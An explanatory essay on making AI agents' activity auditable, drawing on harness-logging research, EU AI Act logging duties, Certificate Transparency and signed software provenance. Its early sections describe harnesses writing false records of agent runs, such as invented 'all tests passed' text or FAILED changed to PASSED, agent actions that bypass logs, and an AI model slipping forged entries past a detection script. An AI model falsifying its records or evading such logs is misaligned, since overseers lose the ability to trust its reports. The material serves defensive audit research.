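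**The auditor cannot decide the fourth email either.** The gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. Every signature and link in that log verifies, and the auditor would not have known about the fourth email from the log alone. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no matching grant, but the auditor cannot count the email against the agent without knowing who sent it. A gateway record of which program connected might have settled the matter.

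### What real agent software leaves out

The emails are a teaching example, written without running an agent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested working software, specifically the harness, which passes messages between a model and its tools and also records the run.

They first checked the source code of sixteen harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the harness, and thirteen keep nothing close to one. The other three keep a log that the harness only adds to, and one of those logs includes a checksum that the harness computes itself.

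AI models did the reading and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second vendor also found no harness that qualified. Human annotators did not check this finding, but they checked 33 of the audit's other verdicts and agreed with 26, just below the team's standard of 80 percent. The finding still seems plausible, since developers usually write these logs to fix bugs and resume sessions, and have had little reason to plan for a hostile auditor.

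Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and modified the harness to record false accounts of its runs. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model never wrote, stating that every test had passed. As expected, the hash chain verified on all 28 runs, because it covers whatever the harness writes.

An unplanned gap in SWE-agent's records is stronger evidence that an agent's own log can be incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call (a model's request to run a command or edit a file) at a time. When a model sent three calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 calls were missing from the records, and 19 runs were affected. The model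 had sent 21 of the missing calls alongside other calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent does not accept, and the remaining two are unexplained.

Nearly all the missing calls were therefore attempts that the software had refused, so they never took effect. This is a serious gap for an auditor interested in refusals. If an agent tried to delete a database and SWE-agent refused the call because of its format, the saved record would contain neither the attempt nor the refusal.

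Most of the other harnesses did better. Among 365 records that the team had not altered, 33 had faults that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. But a reader who has only the record cannot tell whether it has such a fault.

### Whether a careful reader would notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a false record by reading it closely. They ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks and altered 115 of the resulting records in one place each. They removed an entry, changed one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one), or added one describing something that never happened. Three AI models and a panel of twenty people then judged the altered and original copies separately.

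| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

The team revised its forgery method until a strong model, shown both copies side by side, could not reliably pick the altered one. Readers would presumably catch cruder forgeries more often.

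Gemini flagged 85 percent of the false records, but it also flagged two in five of the clean ones. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 records and 100 of them are false. At the rates in the table, Gemini would flag 85 of the false records along with about 4,100 clean ones, so only one flag in fifty would be correct. Claude would flag 49 false records and about 500 clean ones. With either model, the auditor would spend most of the time investigating clean records.

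In 74 to 91 percent of cases, the models correctly named the fault that the agent had been working on when given the record. They were worse at judging their own evidence. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and identify which of them rested on something other than the agent's own words. The models overstated the share of such passages by 18 to 55 percentage points.

Newer models will probably catch more alterations that leave an inconsistency in the record, but a clean omission may leave none. When the researchers asked Claude directly whether aider's records were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. It rejected all 14 with the invented paragraph, which reported a test run although the record contained no output from one. But when they asked it only to describe what had happened, Claude quoted that paragraph as the agent's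 own report in every case.

### Comparing two records in both directions

The alternative is to keep an independent record and compare it with the first. Dai and colleagues placed a logging program between the harness and the model that stored every request and reply. The sandbox, the closed environment where the agent worked, also logged every program the agent started and every file it changed. Dai and colleagues call this second record the ledger, and the harness cannot write to it.

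Suppose the ledger contains replies A, B and C from the model, while the harness's record contains A, C and D. A script compares them in both directions:

- **From the ledger to the record:** B is missing from the record, so the harness left it out.
- **From the record to the ledger:** D is missing from the ledger, so the harness invented it or changed a genuine reply.

The auditor needs both comparisons, because the first alone would miss D and the second alone would miss B. The script only has to check whether text matches, not whether an entry is plausible. It also needs a short list of exemptions for each format, because some harnesses write messages that never pass through the logging program.

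| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writing falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Held-out records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 (37 before later exemptions) |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The team had not used the held-out records to develop its matching rules, but it added some exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions the team had named beforehand, the script wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 clean records, almost a third.

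The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence because the researchers set every rule and exemption before those records existed. The script reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 clean records, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls, so none of the reports was a false alarm. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5 percent. In later tests of two more harnesses under the same rules, the script raised no false alarms on 56 clean records and reported 52 of 56 alterations, after a correction to how it read one database format.

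A script that never raises false alarms might be too lenient. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 clean records with ledgers from different runs, and the script flagged all 199. This suggests the rules are strict enough, but it also shows that an auditor could wrongly suspect an honest operator of forgery if somebody mislabels a ledger.

### What the ledger missed

One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs was an omission. The other changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the final test output, which is about the most important change possible in such a record. The harness never sends its last output back to the model, so this text did not pass through the logging program. The sandbox can log a program's exit code, the number that signals success or failure, which would have exposed the change.

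Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to slip one false entry into each of 100 records. The script caught all 65 entries that contained new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence, because it checked only that the sentence occurred somewhere in the ledger. A forger could copy a truthful "all tests pass" from the end of a run to a point where the tests were still failing. The team then tightened the rule so that a repeated sentence needs a separate match in the ledger, except for tool outputs. The new version caught all 50 attempts in the second of two rounds, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records in one format.

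The ledger proves that a model made a statement, but not that the statement is true. If a model writes that it has tested its work when it has not, the sentence appears in both records, and the script reports no mismatch.

The researchers also tested a harness that replaced the output of a failing test with a passing one before either the model or the record received it. The log of messages to the model therefore contained the same false result as the harness's record. The exit codes exposed the substitution in all 11 runs where it took effect, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs. This worked because a test program returns a number that the sandbox can log separately, but no such number exists for whether a legal summary is accurate or a refusal was justified.

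The ledger adds little overhead. It delayed each call to the model by about a millisecond and took up just under three times as much storage as the records themselves. All the tasks were coding jobs of seven minutes or less in one team's sandbox, so the detection rates may not hold for agents that work for days across several companies' systems.

### Who can keep the independent record

The auditor has to trust whoever keeps the independent record, and that record must cover every route by which the agent can act. The email example has the first problem, because the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway all belong to the same firm. The proof treats the server and the gateway as independent because other teams run them, which is reasonable if the suspect is the agent or the team in charge of it.

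An outside auditor has to allow for dishonesty anywhere in the firm. The firm could delete c from the gateway's log too, and the honest and dishonest histories would again leave identical records. Dai and colleagues likewise assume that whoever runs the sandbox is honest. The auditor needs a record kept outside the firm to guard against a dishonest operator.

One possible source is the company that supplies the model. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

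A firm that rents its model could use this check, but an AI company that runs its own model could not, because it would supply both records. Its auditor would instead need signed receipts from users, copies of the agent's emails from the people who received them, or data from taps on a data centre's network cables (covered in a later section). In the email example, the press office that received tx-23 has a copy that the firm cannot delete.

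The auditor still has to trust somebody, but deception is harder because the operator now needs the other record-keeper to omit the same event. Sardianos and colleagues argue that no design can defeat a dishonest record-keeper within a single organisation, and that the most a design can do is make the deception show up as a mismatch between different organisations' records. They would therefore require matching evidence from independent organisations before an investigator names a responsible party.

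The objection that an agent can act through routes the log doesn't cover is harder to answer. Sardianos and colleagues' design puts recorders at five points: where an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a deleted entry leaves a gap in the sequence, but an action that takes another route leaves no gap. The operator therefore has to publish, before the system starts work, a list of the routes it records and the routes it knows it doesn't record. Nobody has yet built the system, and its overhead at full scale is unknown.

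On a small scale, an operator can block network routes that bypass the logging program. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the only way out of the harness's network was through that program, and no connection bypassed it. This is much easier to arrange for one program in a sandbox than for a company with thousands of servers, and an outside auditor would have to inspect the setup to know it was in place.

Where complete coverage is impossible, the operator can make a narrower claim. For example, it might be able to support the claim that a person approved every attachment sent through the mail gateway. If the agent could also upload files through a web browser, the operator could not extend that claim to every document that left the firm.

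An auditor needs a complete record to confirm a claim about all of an agent's emails, but not to refute it. A record that covers a tenth of the emails cannot prove that all of them had approval, but a single unapproved email in that tenth can prove that the claim is false. An incomplete independent record is therefore still useful to an auditor, and it creates a risk for an operator that does not know which emails it covers.

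### What European law requires of logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs but not an independent record. *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events ..." throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation.

The article lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not define which events are relevant. It does not mention hashes or anchoring, or specify who should write the logs.

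Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The company being examined therefore normally holds the evidence.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Article 12 without changing its wording. The article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are high-risk under the product rules in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their designs change significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An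 agent that sends emails is not high-risk merely because it is an agent, so the firm in the example might have no duty under Article 12.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors are also insufficient because they don't record how people exercised their oversight. For example, a timestamped click for email tx-23 shows that somebody's account confirmed the email, but not whether that person had opened the attachment.

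The July amendment strengthens enforcement. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can order an operator to give access and keep relevant data, and it can appoint independent auditors. Operators that supply incomplete or misleading information can face fines. These powers can secure the operator's log, but the AI Office still needs another source to discover any action the operator never recorded.

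*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes that standards require a second record-keeper for every class of consequential action, and a routine comparison of the two records. The technical standards that support the Act could include such a rule without any change to Article 12. A European standard on logging was still awaiting approval at the end of September 2026.

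## Certificate Transparency: public logs of website certificates

A website certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser uses the certificate to check that the encrypted connection leads to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities, or issuers, sign these statements. Browsers trust hundreds of issuers, and any of them can sign a certificate for any address. If one signs a certificate for the bank by mistake or after a break-in, whoever holds the matching key can impersonate the bank to customers whose traffic they can intercept, and the browser shows no warning. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), hackers used the keys of the Dutch issuer DigiNotar to issue hundreds of certificates in 2011.

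That attack prompted Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that website owners can check for certificates they never requested. Most browsers reject a certificate that comes without evidence of logging, whereas an AI agent's email is delivered even if nobody has logged it.

### How a certificate gets into a log

Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, describe the usual sequence:

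1. The issuer sends a draft of the certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically 24 hours. The technical name for this promise is a signed certificate timestamp.
3. The issuer copies the promises into the final certificate and signs it.
4. The browser checks the issuer's signature and the promises. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require two promises, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days, and they must come from at least two log operators.
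5. The website's owner, or a monitoring service acting for the owner, reads the new entries and looks for certificates that the owner did not request.

Each log is a Merkle tree, so a monitor can use consistency proofs to check that nobody has removed an entry it has already seen. If an issuer signs a bad certificate, which the system does not prevent, the website's owner has a chance to find it, have the issuer revoke it and complain to the browser makers, who can stop trusting the issuer. Browser makers stopped trusting Symantec after monitors found unauthorised certificates in the logs. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert in 2017, as reported in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*.

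### Why issuers do not leave certificates out

Ayer (2018) explains in *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* that the logs would be useless if browsers accepted unlogged certificates, because an issuer could leave out the bad ones. When browsers reject unlogged certificates, an attacker who wants a working certificate has to submit it to at least two logs, and an honest log will publish it.

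Even an honest mistake by an issuer can quickly lead to browser errors. In December 2025, the issuer IdenTrust reported that it had logged a certificate but had relied on a log that some versions of Chrome did not yet recognise. As a result, a customer got Chrome's error for certificates without acceptable promises.

The pressure to log certificates works only where software checks that they are logged. Most programs that look up internet addresses do not check, so an attacker can use an unlogged certificate against them. Issuers could also leave certificates not intended for browsers out of the logs. Chrome now requires the issuers it trusts to log every certificate, which narrows this gap. On 1 June, DigiCert (2026) ended its customers' right to opt out of logging.

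Strict checking can also do harm. *When log list users go bad* (DeBlasio, 2025) describes Android apps that crashed on opening because of a misconfigured library for checking the promises. The fault affected tens of millions of users, including customers of McDonald's, UPS and several banks. Google Chrome now offers apps that use such libraries a fixed list of logs with two "mimics" on it (*Certificate Transparency*). The mimics record nothing, and anyone can download their signing keys and produce the promises the apps look for. Apps that use this list therefore keep working but get no protection.

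### What could play the browser's part for AI

The closest equivalent for AI would be software that shows an answer only if it comes with a valid log receipt. The following example extends this idea to chatbots and is not a published design.

Suppose a law firm's staff use a chat service through software the firm bought from a different company. The operator of the chat service sends each answer with a receipt from an independent log. The software hashes the answer and displays it only if the receipt covers that hash. If the operator leaves a conversation out of the log, a lawyer sees an error message and complains. The operator therefore has a reason to log conversations, just as a certificate issuer has a reason to log certificates.

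The software has to do the checking, because most people will not. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes receipts that tell users which model and settings produced an answer, but concedes that most users would ignore the labels.

A certificate issuer does not control its customers' browsers, but a chatbot's operator usually supplies both the model and the app, and could release a version of the app that skips the check. Business customers and developers who connect to a model through their own software can more easily insist on receipts.

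A more serious difficulty is that the user may not want a record. A visitor to a bank's website benefits when the browser rejects a forged certificate, but someone who asks Grok to undress a photograph wants the picture and would switch to any app that showed it without a receipt. The check therefore works best for ordinary conversations and worst for harmful ones that both the user and the operator want to hide. It also does not help make a log of refusals complete, because the software has no output to withhold from a user whose request was refused.

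### Receipts that users keep

Users could instead keep their receipts without blocking anything. An auditor would collect receipts from volunteers and check them against the operator's log. As with Beshane's decision receipts, a receipt without a matching entry would count against the operator. If an operator issued receipts for 500 conversations and then dropped those conversations from the log, any one of the 500 users could expose the omission by giving the auditor a receipt.

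The operator could avoid this risk by never issuing a receipt for a conversation it meant to hide. A missing receipt is weak evidence, because the user might have deleted it. The user's software would at least have to report when no receipt arrived, so that the auditor could look for a pattern.

*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller record of this kind for chat services. A hash links each question and answer to the one before it. Each conversation has a Merkle root, and the roots of all a user's conversations combine into a single account root. The user and the server both sign the account root, so the server cannot later replace an answer without contradicting the root it signed.

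The design also has a user's devices exchange their signed roots over an encrypted channel. If the server has shown a phone one history and a laptop another, the devices find the conflict, and the user has both roots, each signed by the server. When a user deletes a conversation, the server replaces the conversation's root with one that marks the deletion and still commits to the earlier state. In a prototype, the extra data came to 0.9 percent of storage for 21 kilobytes of text.

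Xing and colleagues decided against a public log because chats are private and because a log that can only grow handles deletions and edited prompts poorly. Their design is useful in a dispute over a known account, such as a lawsuit about what a chatbot told someone. It is less useful to an auditor of the whole service, because people who used the chatbot for something illegal are unlikely to hand over their account roots.

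The receipt can also come from whoever receives an AI agent's action, as *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes. In the earlier email example, the press office's mail server would sign for the document it received. In *EigenAI* (2026), the user's software signs each request, and the operator publishes a signed receipt with hashes of the request and the output. Signed requests would make it harder for an operator to pad its refusal count with invented requests from real customers, but the operator could still open its own accounts and sign requests from those.

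### When a log does not keep its promise

A browser can accept a certificate before it appears in any log, because the browser relies on a log operator's signed promise to add it. A dishonest operator could sign this promise for an attacker and never publish the certificate. Monitors would find nothing wrong because they would not know that the promise existed.

The browser could request an inclusion proof from the log, but this would reveal to the log's operator which site the user was visiting. The proof might also not exist for another 24 hours. Treitz and Künnemann found no major browser that makes this check itself. Browsers instead require promises from different logs, so an attacker would need the help of two dishonest operators out of the seven or eight that browsers accept.

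Chrome also checks a small sample of promises after the connection. Wang (2022), in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, received an outline of the method from Chrome's engineers, and Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, obtained the numbers. For a user with default settings, the check works like this:

1. Chrome selects about one connection in 10,000 and picks one of the certificate's promises at random. It skips promises on a stored list of 1,024 common ones.
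2. It computes the hash of the matching log entry and sends Google only the beginning of that hash.
3. Google returns the endings of all the hashes it knows that start the same way.
4. If the browser finds its own hash among them, it stops. If the hash is missing and should be there, the browser uploads the certificate, the promises and the name of the site.

Google therefore learns only that the user visited one of several sites, unless the check fails. For users who have chosen enhanced protection, Chrome sends Google the full details of every sampled connection. Chrome makes no checks for users who have turned off its Safe Browsing feature.

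Chrome's team first proposed a hash of 12 bytes, or 96 bits, which makes accidental matches very unlikely. In the discussion under *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021), Tom Ritter objected that a dishonest log can keep generating promises until the hash of one matches that of an entry Google already knows. If Google knew four billion entries, this would take about 2^64 attempts instead of 2^96. DeBlasio replied that the team would probably choose a longer hash.

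The lookup is also less private than its designers intended. Lehmkuhl pointed out that over 95 percent of page loads go to the million most popular sites, so Google can usually ignore the rest and narrow the site a user visited to about two candidates. DeBlasio acknowledged the oversight but thought little privacy was lost, because Chrome samples so few connections and an observer still wouldn't know which of the two sites the user had visited.

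The checks have caught failures, including unlogged certificates from the log Sabre 2025h1. They offer little protection against an attacker who uses a forged certificate on one person, since a single connection has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sampled. DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the checks were useful for finding accidental faults in logs but not for stopping a targeted attack.

DigiCert's logs had such a fault in March 2025. Google warned the company on 17 March that its logs were missing their deadlines, and DigiCert's engineers investigated the next day and reported no major problem. By 27 March, Chrome's sampled checks were regularly finding missed deadlines in two of the logs. In a third, certificates were in the database but still missing from the tree several days later. DigiCert attributed the failures to an overloaded database, alerts that staff received but did not act on,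 and confusion over who was responsible (Blevins, 2025, *DigiCert working to address log issues*). Chrome retired all three logs.

An outsider could prove such a failure by producing the signed promise and a complete copy of the log that matches a root signed after the deadline and does not contain the certificate. The log would not show whether the cause was an overloaded database or an attempt to hide something. To judge that, an auditor would need emails, alerts and interviews.

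Let's Encrypt (2025) lists the merge deadline among the weaknesses of the older log design. Newer software such as Google's TesseraCT waits until the certificate is in the tree before it signs anything. When the log Halloumi2026h1 broke down in March 2026, it therefore rejected about 21 million requests overnight instead of promising to add certificates and then missing the deadline. Van Pelt (2026), in *halloumi2026h1 issue*, reports that the log recovered the next day without anyone knowing why. The receipts in Kamimura's refusal draft have the same advantage as the newer logs, because each already contains an inclusion proof.

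Users of an AI service could check the operator's log the way Chrome does, but with better privacy. Suppose a user's receipt contains a salted commitment to the conversation. The user's software would send the first few characters of the commitment and receive all the log entries that start with them. If the commitment was missing from those entries, the software could send the receipt to the auditor without revealing the conversation, because nobody can learn the conversation from the commitment without the salt. A failed certificate check, by contrast, normally exposes the site that the user visited. Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: SCT Auditing in Certificate Transparency*, note that many proposals leave open how a browser could report a missing certificate privately.

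### When a log shows different versions of itself

A log operator can also put the certificate in a tree that only the victim sees. *Gyokuro* (2026) gives an example in which the operator shows browsers log A, which contains the malicious certificate, and shows monitors log B, which does not. Both logs are append-only, so every inclusion and consistency proof is valid. Each party can check the log only against roots it has already received, so it can discover the split view only by comparing roots with someone who has seen the other version.

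Researchers call the exchange of roots "gossip". If a browser passes its root to a monitor, the monitor requests proof from the log that the log's current tree extends the browser's tree. A log with two versions of its tree cannot produce that proof.

Treitz and Künnemann used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, to work out whom each method could blame. Gossip can expose the log but not the issuer, because the monitor has two conflicting roots but not the certificate. It cannot tell whether an issuer signed a false certificate or the log hid a valid one. Chrome's sampled checks can expose both, because a failed check gives Google the certificate as well as the log's promise. An auditor who found conflicting roots for an AI log would likewise know that someone had tampered with it, but would need users' receipts to find out what was missing.

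Gossip has never become common. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) found no method in wide use, and Treitz and Künnemann still treat it as an academic proposal eight years later. Browsers have no standard way to contact one another, and many are behind home routers that block incoming messages. Gossip also fails when an attacker controls all of a device's connections. *Follow up from weekly meet* (Dahlberg, 2026) gives the example of the iPhone that the FBI wanted Apple to unlock after the San Bernardino shooting. Investigators had the phone and could have kept it from comparing its view of a log with anyone else's.

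Witnesses avoid this problem by comparing roots in advance. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed for a log. When the log issues a new root, the witness checks the consistency proof before adding its signature. A phone that accepts only roots with enough witness signatures is protected even if it cannot contact anyone, because the attacker would need witnesses to sign a second version of the log.

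If a log has ten witnesses and phones accept a root with three signatures, the log could show one version to three witnesses and another to the remaining seven. A Hacker News commenter, agwa, points out that monitors would then have to require eight signatures, because any group of eight must share at least one member with any group of three. The shared witness must also be honest, or it could sign both versions. The commenter adds that monitors should check the root's date, since a log can hide its latest entries by presenting an old but valid root. Some of van Pelt's logs briefly served an out-of-date root by accident after a reboot during the March 2026 breakdown, and an engineer on Chrome's team noticed.

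Witnesses are still at an early stage. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 devices held by trusted custodians around the world, but one team at Google runs the project behind all of them. The article also lists logs monitored by an earlier witness network. These are mainly for software, and none is for website certificates. In 2026, the Google team was still preparing its own Transparency.dev production witness. IPng Networks, which runs van Pelt's logs, has a testing witness and a staging witness but no launch date for its production one. Treitz and Künnemann's survey of browser policies mentions no requirement for witness signatures.

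Witnesses would be the easiest part of the system for an AI operator to use. They never read a log's entries, so they work the same way whether the entries are readable certificates or salted hashes. For the same reason, their signatures are not evidence that an entry is true or that the operator has logged everything.

### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina signed twelve certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 without permission. Cloudflare uses that address for a service that helps millions of devices find websites. Anyone who had one of the matching keys and could intercept the traffic could have impersonated the service to software that trusted Fina. Windows trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems did not.

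Fina said the certificates were for internal tests and that somebody had entered the wrong addresses. It had sent all twelve to the public logs, where they appeared in plain text. According to Cloudflare's timeline, Fina revoked five within 33 minutes and four more after 19 to 42 days. The remaining three were still valid on 1 September 2025, when someone posted about a suspicious certificate on Hacker News. Fina had issued the first of the twelve more than eighteen months earlier.

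Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it runs certificate logs and sells a monitoring service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. But its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Cloudflare also had too many certificates for staff to review the alerts by hand, and it had not switched alerts on for all its own domains. Even after the Hacker News post, staff misjudged two direct reports, and the right team learned of the problem only on 3 September, from a message to a public mailing list.

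Cloudflare declared an incident at 12:08 and had found nine of the certificates in the logs by 12:23. Each carried Fina's signature, so Fina could not plausibly deny having issued it. The entries also gave the dates, addresses and other names on each certificate, which let Cloudflare warn Microsoft and ask for all the certificates to be revoked. Cloudflare also searched the logs for unauthorised certificates from other issuers and found none.

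The logs could not show whether anyone had used the certificates. Fina said it had kept the keys in its own systems and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare looked for signs that someone had rerouted its traffic and found none, but it could not rule out interception closer to a user. The logs also could not prove that there were only twelve certificates. Fina did not need browsers to accept its test certificates, so it could have left some out of the logs without consequence, which is why Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Chrome's 2026 rule that issuers must log every certificate would not have changed this, because it applies only to issuers that Chrome trusts.

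Monitoring has gaps even when the logs are sound. *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair* (Stradling, April 2026) describes a log that could not deliver a block of 256 entries. The damage probably dated from a server failure, but it went unnoticed for about six days because nobody requested that block. Monitors that already had copies had no reason to request it again. In January 2026, the operator of another log took it offline while Chrome still accepted its promises. The discussion in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) shows that Ayer noticed within minutes and asked Chrome to stop accepting them. Much of the system's security seems to depend on a few attentive people like him.

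A monitoring company can also find a bad certificate and not report it. To guard against this, Treitz and Künnemann suggest that monitors give browsers signed receipts for the version of the log they have seen. If the website's owner later found the bad certificate, the receipt would show that the monitor could have reported it. They present the scheme as a demonstration rather than a worked-out proposal. An AI regulator could face similar questions about an auditor that had access to a log and reported nothing.

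### Reading certificates and reading hashes

The person who posted on Hacker News could see that something was wrong without help from Fina or Cloudflare, as could anyone who knew a little about certificates. The certificates named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and listed websites such as test1.hr next to one of the best-known addresses on the internet. Most of the website names were not registered.

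If the logs had contained only salted hashes, that person would have seen twelve random strings among billions, and Cloudflare could not have searched for its own address. With unsalted hashes of the addresses, Cloudflare could have looked up 1.1.1.1 because it knew what to hash, but someone browsing the logs would still have had no reason to stop at those entries. The certificates would probably have gone undiscovered even then, because Cloudflare was not looking.

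AI operators have good reason not to publish prompts in plain text, so outsiders cannot search their logs for problems the way they search certificate logs. An outsider can check that a hashed log only adds entries and that its roots match, but cannot tell from the hashes whether the system gave out instructions for a nerve agent. Someone has to open the entries first, so the auditor must choose which ones to request without knowing where the problems are.

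Certificates also name the party with the most reason to complain. Cloudflare knew which certificates it had ordered, so it could tell that Fina's were unauthorised. A chatbot user who has kept receipts can check their own conversations in a similar way. A woman whose photograph a stranger has given to Grok is in a much weaker position, because she has no receipt, she does not know the prompt, and the log does not contain her name.

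## Signed build records for software and camera images

Software developers publish provenance records, which are similar to website certificates. Each is a signed statement that a file, identified by its hash, came from particular source code through a particular build process. Some cameras now sign comparable statements about photographs. An AI operator that signs the hash of a model's output does much the same thing, and the public failures of the software and camera systems suggest where its signatures could mislead an auditor.

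### From source code to signed statement

Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into the package that users install. Anyone can read the source of an open-source program, but few users could tell whether somebody had added instructions to the package that are not in the source.

GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) announced build records for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and used version 1.2.0 of the sigstore package as an example. The record follows a format from the in-toto project. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the "subject" gives the file's name and hash, and the "predicate" contains the claim about the file. In the sigstore example, the subject contains a SHA-512 hash beginning 16bf7e5b. For an npm package, the claim covers the exact version of the source code, the build instructions and the service that ran them.

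A typical release has five steps:

1. The project runs its release instructions on a build service such as GitHub Actions, which fetches the source code and produces the package.
2. The build software hashes the package and writes the statement.
3. The build presents a temporary token that identifies the project and its release instructions. Sigstore, a free signing service, accepts the token and issues a certificate in the project's name, which the build uses to sign the statement.
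4. Sigstore records the signature in Rekor, its transparency log.
5. The project uploads the package and the signed statement to npm.

Developers have no permanent signing key to guard, but anyone who controls the build while the token is valid can sign as the project.

How far a user can rely on the statement depends on the build service. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), is a set of industry guidelines that grades these services. SLSA's *Build* levels start at 0, for no record at all, and rise to 3:

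- **Level 1:** a statement exists, but it may be unsigned and is trivial to forge.
- **Level 2:** a hosted service generates and signs the statement, which protects the package against tampering after the build.
- **Level 3:** the service also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing secrets out of their reach. This protects the package against tampering during the build.

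### What a verifier checks

Provenance achieves nothing unless somebody inspects it, as SLSA's *Build* guidance for verifiers points out. The inspection has three main steps:

1. Check the signature, and look up the build service in a list of trusted services and the highest level the verifier accepts from each.
2. Hash the package and compare the result with the hash in the statement.
3. Compare the build service, the source repository (where the project keeps its code) and the build settings with the values expected for that package. Reject any setting the verifier does not recognise.

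A verifier that skips the last step is easy to fool. Anyone can copy an open program, add malware, build it on GitHub and get a valid statement for the result. The statement correctly names the copy as the source, so the verifier will reject the package only if it compares that source with the official one, which it has to know in advance. One method in the guidance is to accept the first version of a package on trust and raise an alert if the record for a later version differs.

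It is tempting to treat a package that passes all three steps as safe, but that merges three separate claims:

- **The file is unchanged.** Its hash matches the one in the signed statement.
- **The stated process produced it.** The official source code, built according to the official instructions, yielded this file. The verifier relies on the build service for this.
- **The file is harmless.** None of the steps tests this. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance does not guarantee that a package is free of malicious code.

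### TanStack: malware with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, an open-source project for web developers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) lists 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all released within about six minutes. The malicious packages stole access keys from the computers that installed them. The attackers had run their own code inside TanStack's official release process, so they could sign the packages under the project's genuine identity. Unit 42, a security research team, describes them as the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance.

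A verifier who followed all three steps would have accepted these packages, because the signatures were valid and the statements named the expected build service, repository and release instructions. SLSA (2026) confirms in its analysis of the attack that all these details were accurate.

Users received exactly what the attackers had signed, so the claim that the files were unchanged was true. The claim that TanStack's release process had run was also true, but the packages were not what its source code and instructions should have produced. The build service recorded which process ran but could not record that an intruder's code was running inside it.

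npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, as SLSA points out in its analysis, although several reports said the packages had Level 3 provenance. Level 2 does not require the service to isolate builds from one another. SLSA also says that a Level 3 service would have prevented this attack. It has an interest in saying that a higher level of its own standard would have worked, but the claim is plausible because the Level 3 rules explicitly forbid the weaknesses that the attackers used.

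The provenance did not expose the attack. According to the project's own account, summarised in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), outside researchers raised the alarm after about 20 minutes, and TanStack's own monitoring missed it. TanStack admitted that the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the project's tests. Both release runs failed but still produced packages. An alert for that combination would have caught the attack within minutes, but standard provenance-checking tools do not check whether a run succeeded.

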